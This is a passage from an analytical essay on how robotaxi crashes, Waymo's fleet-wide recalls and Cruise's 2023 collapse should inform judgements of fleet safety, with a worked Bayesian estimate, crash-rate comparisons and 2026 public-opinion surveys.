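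The recall would have been necessary anyway. But Cruise had a software fix by November, and a suspension for a driving fault alone could have ended once the DMV had checked the fix. The DMV also wanted Cruise to explain why it hadn't shared complete data. Waymo later recalled its whole fleet over how its cars handled school buses, and again over how they handled flooded roads, and kept operating, though the incidents behind those recalls were far milder.

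Cruise also lost its leaders over its handling of the crash. Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24% of its staff and cancelled its expansion plans, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

GM kept funding Cruise for another year, then stopped on 10 December 2024. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, but didn't mention the crash. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring it. The three fines total about $2.1 million, less than one day of those savings.

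Cost is therefore a serious explanation, and GM was scaling back its electric car plans at about the same time. But cost and competition were connected to the crash. Cruise was already expensive before October 2023, and GM kept funding it while it was opening in new cities. After the crash, GM was funding a business that had lost its main market, while Waymo expanded into more cities. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the robotaxi market as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls" for GM.

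Most likely, the dragging halted the fleet, the incomplete disclosure made it much harder to restart, and the expense made GM unwilling to wait. GM might have given up eventually without the crash, but probably not as soon.

Passengers had little to do with the end of Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco, which came 22 days after the crash. For the first few of those days, the public didn't know about the dragging. The company's collapse shows how quickly regulators and an owner can withdraw their trust, but not that riders had done so.

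## When one crash is evidence about every car in the fleet

The basic argument for the single-driver model is that cars running the same software tend to do the same thing in the same situation. If the software caused one crash, as Cruise's caused the dragging in San Francisco, every car in the fleet probably has the same fault.

Human drivers' mistakes are much more independent of each other than the mistakes of cars running the same software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one driver in a thousand would misjudge an oddly loaded truck and hit it. If two taxi drivers come across the truck, the chance that both hit it is one in a million. Suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that a robotaxi company's software misjudges the truck. If two of the company's cars come across the truck, the chance that both hit it is close to one in a thousand, because whatever fooled the first car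 will probably fool the second.

Two Waymos hit the same pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle that put it across two lanes, when the first Waymo hit it. The tow truck's driver carried on, and the second Waymo hit it a few minutes later. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. It recalled the software in 444 cars. The two crashes don't show that every Waymo would have hit the pickup, so it would help to know how many others passed it safely that day.

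### Faults in the whole fleet

The table shows six of Waymo's recalls, with the number of cars in each and the incidents that led to it.

| Fault | Cars recalled | Incidents behind the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging a towed pickup (2023) | 444 | 2 collisions |
| Passing stopped school buses (2025) | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions |
| Not stopping for flooded lanes (2026) | 3,791 | 1 car on a flooded road |
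| Entering freeway construction zones (spring 2026) | 3,871 | At least 13 entries |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (autumn 2026) | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals (2026) | 4,488 | 1 collision |

In the hand-signal case, a Waymo followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something briefly obstructed the officer, and the car was in a collision (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo updated the software because of one car's behavior in this incident.

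The construction-zone fault is the clearest case of many cars making the same mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five incidents in Phoenix on 19 April in which Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane into lanes with active construction. Waymo traced the errors to its software, which had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If seven taxi drivers had driven between the cones on one day, we would first suspect that the cones had been set out badly.

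The affected software dates back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for four years. Driverless Waymos did not use freeways from 2021 to 2024, as Teoh and colleagues note. Their safe miles on city streets in those years could not have revealed the fault.

### Fixes that did not hold

An autonomous vehicle company can replace the software that drives its fleet overnight, while a taxi firm can't replace all its drivers that fast. If the new software doesn't have the fault that caused a crash, the crash is evidence about software the fleet no longer uses. But Waymo has twice announced a fix for a fault and then had more incidents of the same kind.

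Waymo finished installing its school bus fix on 17 November 2025. Austin's school district complained to NHTSA of 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it for 12 days after the letter. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports 24 violations by mid-January, so ten occurred in the ten weeks after the letter, a period that included the winter holidays. The NTSB is investigating incidents on 12 and 14 January.

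In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the new software. In one of the Austin cases, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

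St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. A later update may have worked, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody sees and reports what it did.

The freeway fix had a similar history. Every driverless Waymo had the new software by 29 June 2026, but Rivers reports eleven further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered the same closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

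A fix may fail because it leaves the original fault in place, or because another fault causes the same behaviour. NHTSA wants to know which explains the school bus incidents, and engineers need to know to repair the software. A passenger mostly needs to know whether the cars still behave that way. The company's announcement gives her some reason to expect an improvement, but how the cars drive afterwards is better evidence.

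### The power cut in San Francisco

Cars in a fleet can also fail together even when each car's software is working as designed. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stalled at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company suspended its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the stalls to the cars' inability to drive without working signals.

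Waymo explained it differently at the time. It said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars asked at once that the workers fell behind, and the cars waited in the road. If this is right, the problem was that all the cars shared one queue for help, and any one car would probably have managed on an ordinary evening with a single broken signal.

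The single-driver model is right about the scale of this failure but wrong about its cause. The trouble depended on how many cars needed help at the same moment. Someone who pictures one driver would instead look for a mistake that a car makes by itself, and would expect it wherever a signal breaks. A long record of handling isolated broken signals would have been little evidence of how the fleet would cope with a whole district of them.

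### Crashes that are weak evidence

Most crashes that involve a robotaxi reveal little about its software, because somebody else caused them. Teoh and colleagues examined 64 crashes of driverless Waymos from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. All the crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person would, or might, report them to the police. They judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of them. In 28, it was standing still beforehand, like the Waymo in the Phoenix crash that put off the woman in Dallas.

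A robotaxi can still contribute to a crash by stopping where nobody expects it to. A fleet that often did this should be hit from behind more often than other cars. Waymos were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers, though the numbers were small enough that the difference could be chance.

Even when the software is to blame, the fault may hardly matter to a particular passenger. Her risk depends on how often trips meet the situation that triggers it, as well as on how the car responds. Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every car makes this mistake every time, but only one trip in 100,000 meets such a lane. The other 99,999 trips are unaffected. The woman in Dallas can also rule out some faults. A school bus is unlikely to be dropping off children on a Saturday night, and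 a Waymo can't enter a closed freeway lane while the company keeps its cars off freeways.

Differences between cities and hardware also limit the inference, but less than one might think. A car in a dry city has fewer chances to meet a flood, and a car with different sensors may see an obstacle that another car misses. But Waymos entered construction zones in both Phoenix and the Bay Area within a month of each other. Newer hardware also does not guarantee that an old weakness is gone. The November 2026 recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, while the recalls over school buses and construction zones covered only the fifth.

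A software update makes both earlier crashes and earlier safe miles weaker evidence about today's cars. The school bus fault appeared with a new release, so the earlier record around buses was a poor guide to how the updated cars would behave. A company that asks people to disregard a crash because the software has changed should also stop citing miles driven on the old software. It would be more reasonable to count both and give older evidence less weight.

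A crash is weakest as evidence about other companies' cars. A labelling error on Cruise's map could not make a Waymo drag anyone, because Waymo had its own maps and software. But companies may share suppliers, methods and assumptions, so a crash at one company is some evidence about another, though it is hard to say how much.

### A worked estimate

A simple calculation shows how far one fatal crash should move someone's opinion. Suppose a woman starts with an estimate of 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles for any robotaxi fleet. She holds this view about as firmly as if she had already watched 100 million miles of driving and counted one fatal crash. She then adds new crashes and new miles to the ones she started with:

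$$\text{fatal crashes per 100 million miles}=\frac{1+wk}{1+wm}$$

Here $k$ is the number of new fatal crashes and $m$ is the new distance, in hundreds of millions of miles. $w$ is the share of this evidence that applies to the fleet she is judging. (This is a standard Bayesian estimate for the rate of a rare event.)

Suppose a company drives 200 million miles. For its own fleet, $w$ is 1. With no fatal crash, her estimate falls from 1 to 0.33, based on 1 crash in 300 million miles. One fatal crash would make that 2 crashes in 300 million miles, so her estimate would still fall, but only to 0.67, which is double what it would have been without the crash.

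She then considers a second company and decides that a tenth of the evidence applies to it, so the 200 million miles count as 20 million and the crash as a tenth of a crash. Without the crash, her estimate is 1 divided by 1.2, or 0.83. With the crash, it is 1.1 divided by 1.2, or 0.92. The crash raises her estimate for this company by a tenth.

| Fleet she is judging | No fatal crash | One fatal crash | One fatal crash, safe miles ignored |
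|---|---|---|---|
| The company that crashed | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Another company | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.10 |

The last column shows the easiest mistake to make. If she counts the crash as evidence about the other company's cars but leaves out the safe miles, she gets 1.10 and decides that those cars are more dangerous than she had thought. With the miles included, she should think them slightly safer. Anyone who treats the fleet as one driver when it crashes also has to treat it as one driver for the rest of the 200 million miles. Newspaper readers will find this hard because newspapers don't report each trip a robotaxi completes. eWeek suggests that recalls "tend to stick more than statistics".

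The weights are assumptions, and others could reasonably choose different ones. If she gave her starting view the weight of a billion miles, the crash would raise her estimate for the company that crashed only from 0.83 to 0.92. If she gave it the weight of 10 million miles, the crash would raise her estimate elevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.52. A person who knows very little about robotaxis is therefore right to react more strongly to a crash than an expert, as long as she also lets safe miles reassure her more.

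The tenth is also a guess, and it should change with the cause of the crash. Suppose investigators find that a failed sensor caused the crash, and the other company uses the same sensor. The crash might then count in full against the other company, while only a tenth of the safe miles count. That would raise her estimate from 0.83 to 1.67. If a speeding driver had instead hit a parked robotaxi, the crash should count for almost nothing against either company.

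The formula can also understate the immediate risk, because it treats crashes as unrelated, whereas a shared fault can cause several in quick succession, as it did with the pickup in Phoenix. Her estimate of the long-run rate could be about right even though the risk is much higher until the company finds the fault or keeps its cars away from the situation that triggers it. This is a good argument for pausing a fleet quickly, even after a crash that shouldn't change anyone's long-term opinion much.

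### The measured record

Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare fairly. For most of the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, robotaxi companies had to report every crash to NHTSA, however minor, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They set aside 78% as too minor and kept any they were unsure about.

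This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and counts crashes that hurt someone or set off an airbag. The table shows Waymo's injury figures beside the IIHS rates, all per million miles.

| Area | Reportable crashes, Waymo (IIHS) | Reportable crashes, humans (IIHS) | Injury crashes, Waymo (own figures) | Injury crashes, humans (Waymo's benchmark) |
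|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | – | – | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All areas | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Austin is the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, by 3%. Waymo's rate there is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury rate there was the lowest of the five cities. The early result was probably bad luck, though the two studies count different kinds of crash.

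Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction. That works out to about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The size of these reductions depends on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts its benchmark on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The same adjustment would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study covers the whole urban area.

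Waymo's approach is arguably fairer, since driving downtown is harder than driving in a suburb. But its San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and only 47% below the IIHS one. The comparison is rough because the two cover different years. Waymo does better than either benchmark, but the margin is too uncertain to state to the nearest percentage point.

Injury counts also favor cars that drive empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, so fewer people could get hurt. Teoh and colleagues accept that this is a statistical bias, but they also consider it a real benefit unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it out. They also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Doing better than that average doesn't show that a Waymo drives as well as a careful person could.

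Neither study is fully independent of Waymo. Waymo did one itself, although it uses public crash reports and lets other researchers download the data. The IIHS did the other but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (The starting estimate of 1 in the worked example is about half that.) Driverless Waymos had no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles. At the human rate, we would expect about one over that distance, with a one in three chance of none, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have produced the same record.

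It takes about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is below 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven about twice that distance, 271 million miles, but its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. If there had been a few deaths, that mileage would not be enough to show that Waymo's rate is below the human rate. With two fatal crashes, for example, Waymo's rate could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 2.7, a range that includes the human rate. Waymo's injury record makes a low death rate likely, but it is indirect evidence.

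Neither study measures driving on freeways, so the 95% reduction is not evidence about the freeway construction-zone incidents. The IIHS data also end in December 2024, eight months before the release that introduced the school bus fault. Waymo's data include that episode, and the overall injury rate is still low. A fleet can have a low average injury rate even when every car has the same fault, because the fault affects very few of the millions of miles driven.

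### How regulators and Waymo treat the fleet

American regulators already treat a fleet as something close to a single driver. Waymo's construction-zone recall applied to its automated driving system, the "5th Generation ADS", rather than to a model of car. In both that recall and the school bus recall, Waymo said that 100% of the cars had the defect. Waymo owns all of these cars, so it has no customers to notify and can finish a recall by updating its own fleet.

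Investigators also treat one crash as evidence about the whole fleet. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one crash and an estimated 3,067 vehicles under investigation. If a taxi driver had hit the child, the police would have investigated the driver and perhaps the taxi.

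When a car has no driver, officials also have to address the company. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a letter to Waymo's director of safety and incident management about "the system's ability to follow traffic safety laws concerning school buses". Under a California law in force since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. One car's violation then becomes part of the company's record.

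California's freeway ban shows how to apply the model without applying it too broadly. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026. The restriction covers all of the company's driverless cars in the state, including cars that had never been near a construction zone. They can still drive on city streets, so in Lee and See's terms the DMV's judgement has high functional specificity. Someone who reads about the closed lanes and then refuses a Waymo for a trip across town is generalising further than the DMV did.

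Waymo itself generalised further than the DMV geographically, by stopping its freeway rides outside California too. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance". It may also have wanted to avoid a ban elsewhere. Still, the decision makes little sense unless Waymo thought its cars in Phoenix might do what its cars in the Bay Area had done. When it announced the November recalls, it said they would improve how "the Waymo Driver" handles closed lanes, as if one driver were driving in every city.

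Thinking of a fleet as one driver does mislead people about counts. A person who drove into closed freeway lanes eleven times in six weeks would deserve to lose their licence, but Waymo's software did so while driving a fleet of more than 4,000 cars. The count means little unless we also know how far those cars drove on freeways and how often human drivers make the same mistake. Before the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The board decided on a recall anyway, and Waymo's report to NHTSA leaves out the figures.

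## Robotaxis in daily use from 2024 to 2026

In 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. People in those cities who read about a crash could decide not to book a ride, a choice hardly anyone had in 2018.

Waymo's service has grown since. Its recalls, each covering more or less the whole fleet, included 3,067 cars in late 2025 and 4,488 a year later. Mileage has grown faster. Humanoid Liability gives 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025, and Waymo's own count a year later was 271.3 million. Its cars therefore drove about 175 million miles in those 12 months, nearly twice as far as in all the years before.

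Other American companies publish too little data to track daily use in the same way. Tesla's service area in Austin reached about 440 square miles in November 2026, according to the trade site EVwire, but that figure doesn't measure how many people ride. Most of the evidence about daily use comes from Waymo, which is also the subject of most crash news.

### A cat and a child

In October 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. TribLive reports that video shows the cat under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside it, trying to lure him out, before the car pulled away and crushed him. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes an outcry and demands for stricter regulation.

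This cat's death was a reasonable ground for concern about other Waymos, even though drivers run over cats every day and newspapers rarely report it. Human drivers couldn't have seen under the car either, but most would have noticed a woman crouching next to it and waited. If the software didn't account for her, other Waymos running it would presumably have driven off too. Cruise's car had also moved off after failing to recognise that someone was underneath it.

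Three months later, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimated, using its model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

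But Waymo modeled a human driver in "this same situation", which presumably includes approaching at 17 mph. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a crossing guard, several other children and more double-parked cars were nearby, and that NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution". A careful person might have slowed down before any child appeared, so the Waymo may have been going too fast for that street even if the company is right about the braking.

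The headlines left all of this out, including the fact that the child had run into the road. KQED's was about the federal investigation. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California* made the account sound like a confession, although Waymo had contacted NHTSA the same day and published the details itself.

The articles also brought up earlier incidents, so someone who read only one article learned about several. KQED mentioned KitKat, a dog that another Waymo hit soon afterwards, and a Waymo in Arizona that stopped on a teenage passenger's foot. TribLive mentioned the cat and the dog, and IBTimes UK the school buses. A reporter writing about a taxi driver who hit a child would not list animals that other taxi drivers had hit. Such a list makes some sense for Waymo because its cars share software, but the incidents had little else in common. One involved an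 animal under a stationary car, and another a child running into the path of a moving one.

### Crashes that other drivers caused

Waymo ended its waiting list in Dallas on 4 August 2026 and opened the service to everyone (Rowe, 2026, *Waymo autonomous rides now open to public in Dallas as waitlist ends*). Three days later a man died there after an SUV knocked him into a Waymo.

Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the man was crossing the street when the SUV hit him at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and threw him some 30 feet. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. Waymo said the car had detected him from about 150 feet and started slowing from 24 mph in case he crossed into its lane. The car had slowed to about 5 mph when he hit its left rear side, and it stopped immediately. Police said nobody was at fault.

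FOX 4's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026) seems to have originally had the headline "Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo". That wording makes the two vehicles sound equally responsible and names only the Waymo, which had nearly stopped. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) has a headline that gives the events in the right order, but the title of the accompanying video described him as "struck by car and driverless Waymo".

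The crash began almost exactly as Cruise's had in 2023, with a human driver hitting a pedestrian and knocking them into a robotaxi's lane. Alvarez cites Brad Templeton, an industry veteran, who argues that the similarities largely end there, because Cruise's handling of the aftermath contributed to its shutdown, while Waymo shared its data. Waymo was still operating in Dallas in November, which fits his argument. But this is weak evidence that openness helps, because Waymo's car had slowed, stopped and stayed put, so the company had nothing embarrassing to disclose.

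The Phoenix crash that put off the woman in Dallas happened on 16 November, when a fast-moving SUV hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another Waymo. The SUV's driver had life-threatening injuries, according to a local station that The Machine Record cites. One person from a Waymo also went to hospital, with less serious injuries.

The Machine Record links to reports from four local stations. 12News wrote of a "car slamming into Waymo vehicles", and ABC15 of an SUV "colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles". Arizona's Family said police suspected speeding, though its headline did not make clear who had been speeding. The fourth headline, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026), gave no cause. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Crash in Phoenix Injures Three Near 20th and Van Buren* (2026) said the crash raised "fresh questions about robotaxi safety". The robotaxis were waiting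 at a traffic light, so it is hard to see what those questions would be.

Within a day, some of the press had reported the cause in their headlines, so people's impressions of the crash depended on which station they followed. Every headline named Waymo, but none gave the make of the SUV. Naming Waymo is partly fair, because the company both drives and owns its car, but it means that a crash is treated as news about Waymo whoever caused it.

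On 27 August, a driver in Denver hit the back of a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped, empty Waymo. Nobody was seriously injured. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* described it as the city's first crash involving an empty self-driving car. The headline is fair, but Westword probably would not have covered the crash without the Waymo, and people who remember only that a Waymo crashed in Denver will have one more incident in mind when they think about robotaxis.

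Not every such crash becomes national news. In Los Angeles on 26 July, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit a Waymo carrying riders. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* cites local coverage and Waymo's report to NHTSA, in which two riders alleged injuries.

### What the polls of 2026 asked

Five surveys measured Americans' views of driverless cars between February and May 2026. In the table, "somewhat" answers count as favourable, except in the Los Angeles survey, which reported only "safe" and "very safe". A dash means the published summary doesn't give the figure.

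| Survey | Dates | Sample | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% | 71% |
| University of Texas | February–March | 8,567 adults | Comfort riding alone in an autonomous vehicle | 24.7% | – |
| J.D. Power | April | 2,898 vehicle owners | Comfort riding in a fully self-driving vehicle | Under 25% | – |
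| YouGov | 1–5 May | 1,112 adult citizens | Feeling safe as a passenger in a driverless car | 29% | 61% |
| University of Southern California | 20 February–10 May | 1,280 Los Angeles County residents | Safety of autonomous vehicles from accidents | 9% | – |

The national polls give similar results if Pew's "somewhat comfortable" respondents are counted. Bishop reports that 7% of Pew's respondents would be extremely or very comfortable. Another 16% told Pew they would be somewhat comfortable, for a total of 23%, close to the 24.7% that Batur and Pendyala found. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure, perhaps because it asked about feeling safe rather than comfortable, or because its sample was smaller, with a margin of error of 3.9 points.

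Los Angeles residents seem to consider all travel in the city dangerous, and robotaxis slightly more so. In the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026), only 9% considered robotaxis safe from accidents, compared with 12% for Uber or Lyft with a human driver, 19% for the bus and 27% for private cars. The difference between the 9% and the 12% was not statistically significant.

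More people say they want to ride in a driverless car than expect to feel safe in one. In YouGov's poll, 32% definitely or probably wanted to ride, another 4% already had, and 55% did not want to. The 32% was only a few points higher than the share who expected to feel safe, and curiosity would explain the difference.

YouGov found that 4% had ridden in a driverless car, close to the Pew and University of Texas figures. But Gallup's earlier poll, taken on 1–16 October, evidently in 2025, found about 10%, according to the Miami Herald. The share of people who have ever ridden in one can't have halved over the winter. Perhaps some of Gallup's respondents counted a ride in a Tesla with a human at the wheel.

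None of these surveys can show how the year's later events affected opinion, because interviewing ended before the deaths and injuries in Dallas and Phoenix and before California's freeway ban. Pew and the University of Texas began interviewing a few weeks after the Santa Monica crash, but neither had asked the same people the same questions in December, so they can't measure that crash's effect either.

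### Trends since 2018

Surveys that repeat their questions show little change or a decline. JD Power's index, which combines several questions about comfort with one about buying a self-driving car, was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), a news story from October 2026, is more optimistic and suggests that Americans "may be warming up". Both could be true if people are becoming more willing to try a ride but not more comfortable.

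The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports the longest series, a survey conducted every summer and separate from AAA's annual poll about fear. It found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars, and more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. They also increasingly preferred and trusted driver assistance.

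The foundation counted only licensed drivers who knew at least something about vehicle automation, and that group has probably changed. In 2019 it may have been mostly enthusiasts, while by 2025 it presumably included many people who had only seen robotaxis on the news. Average comfort could then fall without anyone changing their mind. But this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the newcomers should also have lowered comfort with automated trains, unless they happened to like them.

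Drivers became less comfortable with fully automated private cars, which nobody sells, but not with driverless trains. This suggests that bad news about robotaxis didn't turn them against automated transport as a whole. They seem to put automated private cars in the same category as robotaxis, and trains, which run on rails and have no pedestrians to avoid, in another. The survey didn't ask why comfort fell, so crash coverage is only one possible cause.

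Unease also doesn't depend on having robotaxis nearby. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, although the crashes with the most coverage all happened in America. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable too, but they tended to believe that driverless cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones, so their discomfort may be about today's cars rather than machines in general.

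Americans' trust in driverless vehicles has not risen with the vehicles' safety record. According to the Miami Herald, 18% told Gallup in 2018 that driverless vehicles were the safest option, and 13% said so in a later poll. Between the two polls, Waymo grew from a small operation to one with well over 100 million driverless miles and far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers. In YouGov's May poll, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. When asked to compare a driverless car with one they drove themselves, 72% thought their own driving was safer and 8% chose the driverless car.

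The 65% in YouGov's poll are probably wrong about a Waymo on city streets. But YouGov asked them more than two months before IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) publicised Waymo's lower crash rate. It also asked about "a driverless car", which could belong to a company that publishes no mileage, and it is reasonable to doubt a fleet with no public record.

YouGov found that 38% of respondents thought driverless cars were safer than five years earlier, while 22% thought they were less safe. Many respondents correctly saw that the cars had become safer but still rated them far below human drivers. In Lee and See's terms, these answers show a little resolution but poor calibration.

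Some answers also conflict. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 22% felt comfortable walking or cycling near an autonomous vehicle, yet roughly one in four said they would be more willing to cross in front of one than a human-driven car, because they trusted it to stop. A few people evidently distrust the cars in general but still expect them to stop for pedestrians.

### A worse impression and more willing customers

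In YouGov's brand tracking, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while more of them said they would consider using it. This seems to be another conflict, because fewer people should have considered using Waymo if a bad impression kept them out of the cars.

One explanation is that different people moved the two scores. The impression score is the percentage of people with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one, so people who live far from any Waymo service can lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 Americans have a positive view of Waymo, 300 have a negative one, and 100 would consider riding. Over the year, 100 people in towns without the service read about the crashes and go from positive to negative, while 60 people in newly served cities start to consider riding. The impression score drops from 20 to 0 and consideration rises from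 10% to 16%, although no one who turned against Waymo started to consider riding.

Waymo opened in more cities in 2026, so this is plausible. YouGov could check it by comparing cities Waymo serves with the rest of the country.

The same person can also hold both views, because safety isn't the only reason to take a robotaxi. When YouGov asked in May what advantages robotaxis have over taxis with human drivers, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% chose availability at all hours and 34% chose not having to talk to anyone. Only 17% chose fewer accidents. In Los Angeles, 21% of women considered robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% who said the same of Uber and Lyft. Men rated the two about the same.

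Impressions can also worsen for reasons unrelated to driving. In the May poll, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. Someone who worries that Waymo will take her brother's taxi-driving job may rate the company lower without thinking its cars are more dangerous.

Advertising may have raised consideration. Waymo launched its first national brand campaign in June 2026, to coincide with the football World Cup, according to MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026). An effective campaign could have hidden some loss of business from the crashes. YouGov's scores cover Waymo as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of advertising, expansion into new cities and news.

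### Riders, councils and state agencies

People have kept using Waymo despite news coverage of crashes, as the growth in its mileage shows. Its cars drove 175 million miles in the same 12 months that the news covered KitKat, the school buses, the San Francisco power cut, the child in Santa Monica and a flooded road.

It could still have slowed the growth. While a company has more willing passengers than cars, the number of rides depends on the number of cars. Dallas had a waiting list until August 2026. If a tenth of the people on it had given up after reading about a crash, Waymo could have invited the next in line and provided the same number of rides. A loss of customers would shorten queues or lower prices before it reduced the number of rides.

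The published figures don't show a clear case of riders leaving a service after a crash. The closest evidence is the number of people who have robotaxis nearby but don't use them. In YouGov's May poll, 19% of respondents said driverless taxis were available in their city or town, and most of that group (16% of all respondents) had never taken one. In Los Angeles County, 5% had used one in the past year, while 28% had used Uber or Lyft. Crash news may be part of the reason, as may price, habit, or living outside the service area, but none of the surveys included a question about why.

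The effect of official decisions is much easier to see. California's freeway ban in November 2026 is the clearest state-level example. Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. Use fell without any passenger losing trust, because people who wanted those trips could no longer take them.

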